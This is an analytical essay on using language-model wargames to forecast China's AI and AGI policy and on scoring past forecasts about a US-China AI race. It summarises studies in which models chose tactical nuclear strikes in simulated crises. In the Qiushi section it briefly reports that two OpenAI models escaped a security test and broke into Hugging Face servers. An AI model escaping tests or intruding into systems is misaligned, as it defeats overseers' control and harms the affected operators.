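The most detailed public study of language models in a nuclear crisis is *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), by Kenneth Payne of King's College London. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear powers, loosely based on the Cold War rivals, in 21 games totaling 329 turns. Each turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced an intention and then secretly chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

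Claude used tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons in 86 percent of its games, Gemini in 79 percent and GPT-5.2 in 64 percent. Only Gemini deliberately chose all-out nuclear war, and it did so once. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, when a random "accident" built into the game escalated an already extreme choice. None of the three models chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, however badly it was losing.

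Real leaders have behaved differently. No government has used a nuclear weapon since 1945, and Nikita Khrushchev backed down in 1962 and withdrew Soviet missiles from Cuba. Forecasts of Cold War crises based on these models would have wrongly predicted nuclear strikes.

Small changes in the scenario also changed the results a great deal. GPT-5.2 won none of its four open-ended games against the other models but six of eight with a deadline, because it became far more willing to escalate as time ran out. Payne notes that the games with deadlines also used different scenarios, so the deadlines may not explain the whole change. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) ran their own game with AI players as two nuclear-armed states. They think nobody yet knows what causes such escalation. Until someone does, a forecaster can't tell whether an AI playing Beijing escalated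 because of something true about China or because of a phrase in the instructions.

Comparisons with human players are not much more encouraging. In *LLMs as Strategic Actors*, Solopova, Skorik and colleagues (2026) gave six language models the same briefings and options that students at American universities had received in four simulations, one of them about the United States, China and Taiwan. The models chose the same action as the students 25 to 54 percent of the time in the first round and 16 to 33 percent in the second. Each list had three to six options, so random choices would have matched 17 to 33 percent of the time.

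Even close agreement would have been weak evidence about China, since the students playing China had only a short presentation and some reading to prepare them. In 2024, Lamparth and colleagues made a more relevant comparison, between language models and national security experts in a simulated US-China crisis. Payne reports that the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts.

### Does it help to say "you are the leader of China"?

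To simulate a particular government, a researcher usually describes the leader or country to a language model and tells it to act accordingly. The description may change the model's decisions less than it seems to. *ANIMASK* (2026) tested this with fictional characters, comparing each model's choices with and without the character description at 2,824 decision points per model. The models mostly acted in character, but largely because they would have made the same choices without the description. The description did change some decisions, but the model's default behavior limited how much.

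Payne's games had a similar result. The briefing described one of the two leaders as unpredictable. Gemini treated unpredictability as a strategy in 29 percent of its turns and Claude in 14 percent. GPT-5.2 never did, although in one game it played both leaders, including the unpredictable one.

When a description does change the choice, the change may come from a stereotype. Language models learn about China from what people have written about it. That writing includes a lot about *weiqi*, deception and thousand-year plans, but very little about what the Central Military Commission discusses in private. As Johnston pointed out, China has more than one strategic culture, and a model told only to be "a Chinese leader" could draw on any of them. If a researcher specified which one to use, most of the forecast would come from the researcher's own judgment.

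Another idea is to prompt the model in the country's own language. *Geopolitical biases in LLMs* (2025), which also told models to answer as a "Chinese patriot", found that switching from English to French, Russian or Chinese rarely changed a model's position on disputes between countries. But Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, found a large effect in a different task. Nine models advised an invented nuclear power on whether to destroy a rival that couldn't retaliate, with 30 runs for each combination of model, scenario and language. When the country was already winning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended a nuclear launch in 40 percent of runs in English and none in Japanese. In a follow-up experiment with English prompts, telling it to reason in Japanese instead of English cut launch recommendations from 93 to 37 percent.

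Touchent suggests that Japanese text carries the memory of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, which would mean a language model can pick up something like a national attitude. The other results make this less convincing. French also reduced Sonnet's launches to zero in that scenario, and France has nuclear weapons and has never suffered a nuclear attack. GPT-5.2 and the Chinese models Qwen3-Max and DeepSeek V3.2 launched in at least 83 percent of runs in every scenario and language, including Japanese. The experiment did not test the models in Chinese or Russian.

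*GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 language models on 1,535 scenarios, each built on a simple game. In one, a prisoner's dilemma, the defense minister of a mid-sized country must decide whether to accept verifiable limits on autonomous weapons or rush to deploy them while a rival makes the same choice. Grok 4.1 Fast chose to rush deployment and Claude Opus 4.5 chose limits. The Nash equilibrium is for both countries to rush, but both would be better off if both accepted limits.

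The table shows how often some of the models made the choice that was best for both sides together. A stag hunt is a type of coordination game.

| Language model | Maker's country | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Opus | United States | 98% | 70% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | United States | 84% | 84% |
| GPT-5.2 | United States | 59% | 31% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | United States | 9% | 31% |
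| Grok 4.1 Fast | United States | 2% | 20% |
| Qwen3 8B | China | 27% | 85% |
| Qwen3 30B | China | 13% | 38% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | China | 8% | 26% |

The three Chinese models cooperated in 16 percent of prisoner's dilemmas on average, and the 12 American ones in 55 percent. This gap is not good evidence about Chinese strategic culture. Grok and Gemini 3 Pro, both American, cooperated about as rarely as DeepSeek or even less often, and two Qwen models from the same company were 47 points apart in the stag hunt. The test covered only two Chinese companies, so the gap could easily come from how they train their products. The scenarios also don't include an instruction to act as China. An American analyst who used a model to play Beijing would tend to forecast restraint with Claude and a race with Grok.

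### Checking a simulation against real decisions

Wargamers have not always required their games to match reality. Under a working group's definition in *Validity and Utility of Wargaming* (2017), the sponsor's aims must suit a game and shape its design, people must play it as designed, the report must be honest and complete, and the sponsor must accept the game as valid. The group called these conditions necessary but insufficient, and a game could meet them all and still be wrong about what the rival will do next.

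*GPS-Bench* (2026) similarly complains that researchers use language models to study how simulated political and military actors interact without checking whether real ones behaved that way. It uses public records to simulate the people and groups involved in a particular bill, scores the simulations against what those people and groups did, and compares the scores with those of a trivial rule. Researchers could do the same for foreign governments, though Beijing leaves a much thinner public record than a legislature does.

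Famous past decisions are poor tests of a language model's ability to predict because its training data probably describes them. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) mentions WarAgent, a project in which language models simulated the two world wars. A model that takes Germany to war in 1914 may be reproducing the history in its training data rather than predicting Germany's decision.

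Removing the names makes this less likely but creates another problem. *The Prompt War* (Chupilkin, 2025) begins with the question of whether AI would have invaded Ukraine in 2022 if it had been president of Russia. Chupilkin wrote 640 versions of five scenarios with unnamed countries and ran each one 100 times on GPT-4o mini, which answered from 0 (definitely don't invade) to 100 (definitely invade). In one scenario, which closely resembles Ukraine, a nuclear-armed great power has massed 190,000 troops for "winter exercises" on the border of a country that left its sphere of influence three decades ago.

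The average answer in that scenario was 33, although Russia did invade. But the average combines versions in which the war looks easy and popular with versions in which it looks hard and unpopular. A high probability of quick victory added 25 points, and strong support at home added 26. If the two effects are additive, the average is about 58 when both are high and 7 when both are low. So the answer depends mainly on what the researcher tells the model about the war's prospects. To use it as a forecast in early 2022, an analyst would have needed a Russia specialist to judge how easy Putin thought the war would be.

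Chupilkin's 64,000 answers measure GPT-4o mini's responses very precisely, but they don't make the model better at predicting Moscow's decisions. When Chupilkin repeated the experiment with other models, the average willingness to invade ranged from 2 for GPT-4o to 39 for Claude Sonnet 3.5. Running the same model more times reduces the random error in its average but doesn't reduce the differences between models.

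A fairer test would use decisions that governments made after the language model's training text ended, and would compare assigning the model a leader's role with simpler methods. Suppose a model told to act as Xi predicts 13 out of 20 Chinese decisions correctly. If the same model gets 12 right when told only that it leads a major power, the role adds almost nothing. If always predicting that China will continue its current policy gets 14 right, the simulation isn't worth using. The 20 should include decisions that go against the popular image of China, as its early withdrawal of an oil rig from disputed waters did in 2014, because a model relying on a stereotype would get those wrong.

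Researchers would also have to keep a copy of the model they tested. The companies behind Grok 4.1 Fast and Gemini 3 Pro withdrew them before Cobben and colleagues could repeat their runs. A forecaster who had to switch to a newer model might get a different forecast even though nothing in Beijing had changed.

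## How have forecasts about China and the AI race held up so far?

Some forecasts about China and AGI are now old enough to compare with what Beijing has done. Few of these forecasters solved a game-theoretic model, and hardly any gave a probability. But some reasoned from what any great power would want and others from Chinese plans and debates, so their record is some evidence of how well each approach predicts.

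### What people forecast

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a Manhattan Project-style program to develop AGI. One of its members, Jacob Helberg, told Reuters that China was racing toward AGI. He argued that the first countries to exploit rapid technological change can often shift the balance of power. His argument is a rudimentary form of game theory, because it would apply to any large rival.

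Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American AI company Anthropic, made a more conditional forecast in his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. The essay came out days after a researcher resigned from Anthropic and accused the company of gambling with people's lives, as Franzen (2026) recounts in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*. Amodei wanted AI companies and governments to cooperate in slowing down, but he wrote that if American companies slowed by more than their lead, projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party would pull ahead.

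Country researchers made different forecasts. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke, who study AI governance, wrote in The Wire China in 2025 that China did not appear to be racing to AGI. They reported that most of its influential policy advisers doubted AGI was imminent and that its leaders had not made AGI a national target, and they saw no sign of a Manhattan Project-style investment. They thought Beijing mainly wanted companies to adopt AI so that the economy could move beyond cheap exports, and that it was keen to cooperate on AI's risks, including with the United States. Kyle Chan's *China is running multiple AI races*, a 2026 analysis for Brookings, describes Chinese developers as racing toward other kinds of progress because of both constraints on the industry and Beijing's goals.

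These forecasters meant different things by a race. It could be a government paying for a crash program, companies competing to build AGI whether or not their government asks them to, or a country continuing to develop AI when its rival slows down. A forecaster can be right about one of these and wrong about another.

### Plans and spending

In August 2025 China's cabinet, the State Council, set targets for an initiative called "AI Plus". AI devices, agents and applications are supposed to reach 70 percent penetration across the economy by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030, according to Vedomosti's *Communists and AI* (2026). China could meet both targets without building AGI or reaching any milestone before other countries.

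Officials also report progress by how widely AI is used. In August 2026, the state-run newspaper Global Times reported in *China advances global AI governance on all fronts* that more than 30 percent of China's larger manufacturers had adopted AI and that more than 600 million people used generative AI. These figures don't measure the same thing as the targets, so they don't show whether the initiative is on schedule, but they fit the forecast that Beijing would put diffusion first.

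The national plan for 2026 to 2030 fits it less well. In March 2026 Beijing promised in the plan to "explore pathways toward the development of Artificial General Intelligence". Zilan Qian, in *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement* (2026), notes that the Chinese term for AGI could safely be read as "general-purpose AI" in 2017. It no longer can, because the new plan treats AGI and general-purpose large models as separate tracks. But the plan's executive summary doesn't mention AGI, and the government's agenda for 2026 still favored concrete uses. Qian calls Beijing "AGI-curious, not AGI-pilled", where "AGI-pilled" is slang for being convinced that AGI is near and will change everything.

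Xi Jinping's own statements are mixed. In January 2026 he called AI an epochal transformation but warned provincial officials not to treat it as a contest in spending and subsidies, the Polish technology site Telepolis reported in *This Can't Be Stopped Now*. A leader who thought AGI was two years away would probably worry less about wasted subsidies. In May Yu Xiaohui (2026), who heads a state research institute, wrote in the Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, that accelerating AI was a strategic question for China. The armed forces sound even more urgent. In November Zhang Xicheng (2026) wrote in *PLA Daily* that the military had no choice but to strive to be first in intelligentized warfare.

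Singer and Sheehan (2025) offered an explanation for such mixed signals in *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads*, arguing that Chinese policy swings between control and growth as leaders revise their view of China's technological and economic position. This could be a useful forecast because it names a cause that analysts can watch, but it is hard to score for 2026. In July Xi said that AI should run both fast and steadily, and a *Qiushi* website commentary on the speech (2026) explained that stability without speed is stagnation and speed without stability is recklessness. Someone who had forecast a swing toward either control or growth could cite that line as proof.

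On the public evidence, the commission was wrong, or at least premature, to describe the Chinese state as racing to AGI. But this evidence has two weaknesses. A Chinese project could be secret, as the Manhattan Project was, and so might not appear in any published plan. And by the same test the United States would hardly be racing either, since private companies pay for most of its work on AGI. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke nonetheless wrote that American companies were racing to AGI. If companies can race, forecasters have to look at Chinese companies too.

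### What Chinese laboratories are doing

American laboratories increasingly expect to reach AGI through recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces better AI. According to Qian, many Chinese scientists think instead that human-level intelligence requires experience of the physical world. Zhang Peng, the head of the AI company Zhipu (also called Z.ai), describes a version in which developers first build a brain that can handle language and images, then give it hands and feet. The machine predicts what its actions will do, acts, and learns from the result. Because robots take time to act, this loop would run far more slowly than one made only of software.

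These ideas have reached the top of the Party. In April 2025 Zheng Nanning, a professor who thinks of AGI as machines that perceive and act in the physical and social world, briefed the Politburo at a session Xi chaired. Qian also points out that the theory suits China, which has many factories and few advanced chips. The American laboratories' theory suits them equally well, since they have many chips and fewer factories.

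An analyst who searched Chinese documents for American vocabulary could therefore miss a lot. In September 2025 the Shanghai Innovation Institute, a state-backed laboratory, published a system that fed its own experience back into training, and reported that the system had found more than 100 new neural network designs in two days. In February 2026 MiniMax, a company that many people in the Chinese industry thought had no interest in AGI, said that AI was generating 80 percent of its newly committed code. Neither organization mentioned recursive self-improvement, though by most technical readings both were attempting it.

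Qian forecast that Chinese laboratories would build such capabilities without announcing them. The prediction that they would build them has held up. In June 2026 the South China Morning Post's *China races against US for AI's holy grail* described Chinese developers as trying to close the gap in self-improving AI. But by November, contrary to the forecast, Chinese companies were discussing self-improvement openly. Zhipu wanted its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist called recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea", Jacques Thibodeau (2026) reports in *Trump on superintelligence*. Thibodeau's impression is that Chinese companies now believe AGI is coming but do not yet believe superintelligence is.

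This is the most serious evidence against the view that China isn't racing. Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute for AI strategy, had said that spreading AI to everyone mattered more to China than AGI, and Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, had said much the same. Both may have described the government's priorities correctly, but neither spoke for Zhipu. Allison's warning about treating a state as one decision maker applies to country specialists as well as modelers. A forecaster who concluded in 2025 that Chinese companies were not pursuing AGI, because Beijing doubted it was near, would have been wrong within about a year.

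Companies' public statements can also mislead forecasters. Zhang Peng gave his account of AGI shortly before Zhipu sold shares to the public, when he had an incentive to sound ambitious. A company can easily promise that its next model will train itself, and outsiders would find it hard to check.

### When Washington offered chips

American export controls limit which AI chips Chinese companies can buy. When Washington relaxes them, Beijing's response shows how much it wants the chips. A government in a hurry to reach AGI should take whatever it can get.

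Beijing did not do that. In the summer of 2025 Washington allowed Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, to resume selling China a weakened chip called the H20. Chinese regulators questioned the company about the chip's security and discouraged Chinese firms from buying it. At the end of the year Washington agreed to let Nvidia sell the much more powerful H200. Telepolis reported in January 2026 that this had changed little and that Chinese authorities were openly distancing themselves from foreign supplies. But Reuters reported later that month that Beijing had approved a first batch of H200s for a few large companies, so the refusal was not total.

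Beijing may be reluctant to buy foreign chips because it cares little about being first to AGI, or because it cares a great deal but expects the race to last ten years and wants to protect demand for Chinese chips now so that Washington can't cut off the supply later. If an analyst thinks it equally likely that Beijing is sprinting to reach AGI within two years, running a long race, or not racing, each possibility starts at about 33 percent. Suppose the analyst also thinks Beijing would discourage purchases with probability 0.1 in a sprint, 0.6 in a long race and 0.5 in no race. After seeing Beijing discourage purchases, the analyst should put the chance of a sprint at 8 percent, of a long race at 50 percent and of no race at 42 percent. The discouraged purchases therefore count heavily against a sprint but barely help distinguish a long race from no race.

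Helberg's claim that China is racing toward AGI could mean either kind of race. The commission recommended a crash program, which makes most sense against a rival that is sprinting.

### Unable or unwilling

Even a government that badly wants AGI will look relaxed if it can't speed up. Chinese AI leaders openly discuss their constraints. At a meeting in Beijing in January 2026, Lin Junyang of Alibaba said that the United States might have ten to a hundred times as much computing power as China. Yao Shunyu of Tencent cited China's lack of lithography machines, which print the circuits on chips, and its weaker software for using the chips it makes. ChinaTalk translated the discussion in *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026*.

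Writers in Party journals also admit the shortage. Yang Jianlei (2026), in one such journal's feature on what people need as AI grows stronger, concedes that China still depends on others for high-end training chips. But he argues that competition is moving from model size to practical use, where China is strong, and that pressure from abroad will help the country escape the West's reliance on brute computing power. He may sincerely believe this, or he may be making the best of the shortage.

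The RAND model helps show why the difference matters. Suppose Washington is holding back and Beijing puts the shared cost of rushing, *c*, at 10. Suppose also that accelerating would raise Beijing's chance of being first by 20 percentage points if it had ample chips, but by only 5 if it had few. The table shows what Beijing would gain by accelerating, before subtracting the cost, depending on how much more it values first place than second.

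| Extra value of first place to Beijing | Gain with few chips | Gain with ample chips |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | 4 | 16 |
| 40 | 2 | 8 |

With few chips, both governments hold back, because neither gain reaches 10. An outside observer would see the same plans and modest spending in either case. With ample chips, the government that values first place at an extra 80 accelerates and the other still holds back. A specialist who forecast restraint because Beijing prefers diffusion and a modeler who forecast it because Beijing lacks chips would both have been right so far. They would disagree about what happens once China can make or buy enough chips.

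Some of China's constraints have little to do with chips, and these are better evidence of what Beijing wants. Yao thinks Chinese researchers can usually work out how to do something within months once others have shown it is possible, but that too few take risks on unproven ideas. In an essay for ChinaTalk in the fall of 2026, Qian reports that Chinese laboratories pay roughly an eighth of what American ones do, and that DeepSeek had a twentieth of Anthropic's staff at the end of 2025. A government set on winning could raise salaries and hire people without importing anything. Beijing apparently hasn't done so, which suggests some unwillingness, though researchers are less useful to a laboratory that has no chips for them to use.

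### Votes, signatures and summits

China and the United States have also had several chances to accept limits on military AI. In February 2023, both endorsed a general call for responsible use at a conference in The Hague. That December, the UN General Assembly passed its first resolution on autonomous weapons with 152 votes in favor, and China abstained. In September 2024, the United States and about 60 other countries endorsed a more detailed document at a follow-up conference in Seoul, but China declined to. At the next conference, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, 35 of 85 countries signed a set of principles, but the United States and China did not.

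The Seoul document called for human control over the use of nuclear weapons, and China declined to endorse it. Two months later, Xi and President Biden met in Lima and agreed that people should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Beijing had therefore agreed with Washington, as an equal, to something it would not endorse as one of dozens of countries. A government that cares about its status would be expected to act this way. But the Seoul document also covered much else, and Beijing may have objected to those other parts.

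The Lima agreement is weak evidence about whether China will race. Probably neither leader wanted a machine to decide on nuclear war, so neither gave up much by signing. The Party's wish to control its armed forces would also explain why China signed, so modelers and China specialists could both count the agreement as a success for their approach.

Before Trump and Xi met in September 2026, Graylin, Triolo and colleagues wrote in *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* that they expected AI governance might come up. After the meeting, Washington announced an AI dialogue with China and a channel for AI incidents, Axios reported. This supports Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke's claim that Beijing was interested in cooperating. They made it when many Americans assumed that China would never talk seriously about AI's risks. However, each side gives up little by agreeing to talk. It would be stronger evidence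 if Beijing used the incident channel to report an embarrassing failure in a Chinese laboratory.

The two leaders met again in Shenzhen on November 19, 2026, and their governments described the meeting differently. Trump said the next day that they had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans should stay involved in military decisions. Thibodeau found that China's own record was short and not much more detailed. According to a December column by Catherine Thorbecke, the Chinese account was that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". That phrase covers AI in general and does not mention military decisions. Voice of America found no written statement from the talks that included Bessent's version.

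After Lima, by contrast, both governments had published the commitment on nuclear weapons. A forecaster who scores Shenzhen as a Chinese promise to keep people in charge of military decisions is relying on an American official's memory of a conversation. Scoring it as a failure would also go too far, because governments sometimes agree on things they don't publish. Forecasters would do better to leave it unscored until Beijing repeats the commitment in Chinese or denies it.

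### *Qiushi* on an "intelligence explosion"

Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, *Qiushi* warned of an "intelligence explosion" in which AI could develop goals at odds with what people expect and threaten human survival. The British mathematician Jack Good introduced the English phrase in the 1960s for a machine that improves itself until it far exceeds human intelligence. Thibodeau reports that Matt Sheehan, one of the researchers who described the swings in Chinese policy, calls the article the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet.

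How strong it is depends partly on the meaning of the journal's term, 智能爆发, which can also mean a looser "burst" of intelligence. Some Chinese readers took it that way. Good's phrase is usually translated with a different word, 爆炸, which is the ordinary word for a bomb going off. This ambiguity affects any claim that the Party has adopted Good's theory, but not the sentence about human survival.

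Officials had sounded different only two months earlier. China dismissed talk of extinction as fearmongering during the argument in Silicon Valley that followed the resignation from Anthropic, according to Thorbecke's *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026). Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published an essay on AI's dangers on September 13. He put first the threats to social stability, such as deepfakes and influence operations, then cyberattacks that steal sensitive and personal data, and he didn't mention extinction.

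The official press had carried such a warning before the *Qiushi* article. In February, *People's Daily* (2026) interviewed Zeng Yi, a scientist at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, who said it would be better to slow down slightly and secure the foundations of safety than to rush into disaster. *China Daily* (2026) ran an English version headlined "Better slow than sorry". Another contributor to *Qiushi*, Wen Ping (2026), wrote in July about keeping technology a human tool.

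That month OpenAI also disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a security test and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In a commentary on the *Qiushi* website about who should take the blame for runaway AI, Zhong Yan (2026) wrote that more and more people considered loss of control a real risk. Zhong rejected any halt to development and blamed Washington for the incident, saying it had left AI to the market and cared too little about safety.

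Zhong's commentary suggests how a government could come to fear AI more without showing more restraint. If Beijing thinks American carelessness is the main danger, greater fear gives it more reason to demand restraint from Washington than to practice restraint itself. The November article doesn't call for slowing down either. It may express only the journal's own view, but it appeared in the Party's leading theory journal just before a summit, when editors would have had good reason to be careful.

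For modelers, the article is evidence of how bad Beijing thinks a catastrophe would be. Roussel and colleagues argued, mostly from Western evidence, that governments were growing more afraid of one, and the article provides some Chinese evidence for the same trend. It also counts against a claim some specialists relied on, that China's policy elite did not take such scenarios seriously. But it took people who read *Qiushi* to notice the change and debate what the two characters meant. Country specialists can spot a change like this quickly, though forecasts based on last year's reading of Beijing go out of date just as quickly.

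### What China would do in an American pause

Amodei's forecast applies only if American companies slow down by more than their lead, and they haven't. So nobody can score it yet, though its parts can be examined.

One part of the forecast is that China would not slow down as well, and nothing Beijing has published commits it to slowing down. The other part, which Qian disputes, is that Chinese laboratories could use the time to get ahead. When Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead would make slowing down safe, no one had a clear answer. Most seemed to think that a bigger lead was always better.

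Qian thinks much of the worry comes from Chinese advantages that matter little at the frontier. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but industry uses nearly two-thirds of it, and power can't make up for a shortage of chips and memory. The country's large population doesn't give its laboratories much more text to train on, since only about 1.1 percent of web content is in Chinese. Its scientists aren't returning in large numbers either. Of 100 Chinese-born AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at one in 2025.

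These are good reasons to doubt that Chinese laboratories would suddenly speed up, but Amodei's forecast only requires them to keep going. Suppose American companies lead by six months and cut their speed in half, while Chinese laboratories continue at 80 percent of the old American speed. The gap closes by 0.3 months every month, so China catches up after 20 months.

But Chinese laboratories might not be able to keep up that speed. Yao said they were good at reproducing what others had shown to be possible, and Yang described Chinese innovation as following paths that others had opened. American officials also suspect Chinese laboratories of distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. If American laboratories slowed down, Chinese laboratories would have fewer advances to reproduce and fewer models to learn from. If that cut Chinese speed to 60 percent, catching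 up would take 60 months, and at 50 percent it would never happen. The forecast therefore requires an estimate of how much China's progress depends on America's, which neither a general model nor reading Party journals can provide.

In December 2025 Dean Ball, an American policy analyst whom Qian quotes, was relieved that China did not seem AGI-pilled. He warned that dangerous outcomes were very possible if it became so, because latecomers fare worse. If he is right, that is a reason to watch Zhipu and *Qiushi* closely. Qian, however, expects that even if Beijing decided to race, it would not rush to build the software-only AGI that American laboratories have in mind.

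### The forecasts scored

The table gives the outcome of each forecast as of early December 2026. "General" means reasoning from how states or companies behave in competition, and "country" means reasoning from evidence about China in particular.

| Forecast | Date | Method | Outcome | Does it separate the approaches? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helberg: China is racing to AGI | November 2024 | general | no public sign of a state crash program; some companies pursue AGI | partly, in favor of country research |
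| Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke: Beijing puts diffusion before AGI | 2025 | country | right about state plans so far | partly, but a lack of chips predicts the same |
| Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke: China wants to cooperate on AI risks | 2025 | country | dialogue announced; no detailed limits published | no, because talking costs little |
| Singer and Sheehan: policy swings with China's view of its own position | July 2025 | country | unclear, since Xi called for both speed and stability | no |
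| Chan: Chinese developers race along other lines | 2026 | country | partly right; some also pursue self-improving AI | no, because he cites both constraints and policy |
| Qian: laboratories will build self-improving AI without announcing it | 2026 | country | right about the work, wrong about the silence | no |
| Amodei: China pulls ahead if America slows by more than its lead | September 2026 | general | untested | not yet |

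The approaches differ in accuracy in only two rows, both about the Chinese state's priorities, and country researchers did better on both. But someone who knew only about China's 2017 AI plan and predicted that Beijing would stick to it would have done about as well. In Tetlock's research, experts often forecast less accurately than simple rules of this kind.

The score would mean more if the specialists had predicted a change. Two changes in 2026 surprised many observers: the mention of AGI in the Five-Year Plan and the warning in *Qiushi*. Neither the forecasts in the table nor the general forecasters anticipated them. The two changes don't affect how well Helberg's claim has held up.

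The forecasts are also worded in ways that make them hard to prove wrong. "Racing" has no agreed test, and "does not appear to be racing" was a description of 2025 that readers took as a forecast. A better forecast could give the probability that by the end of 2027 the State Council sets a deadline for AGI, or that Beijing lets its companies buy every advanced chip Washington will sell them. If China's chip shortage ended, a specialist who believes Beijing prefers diffusion should still give the deadline a low probability, while someone who thinks only the shortage is holding Beijing back should give it a higher one.
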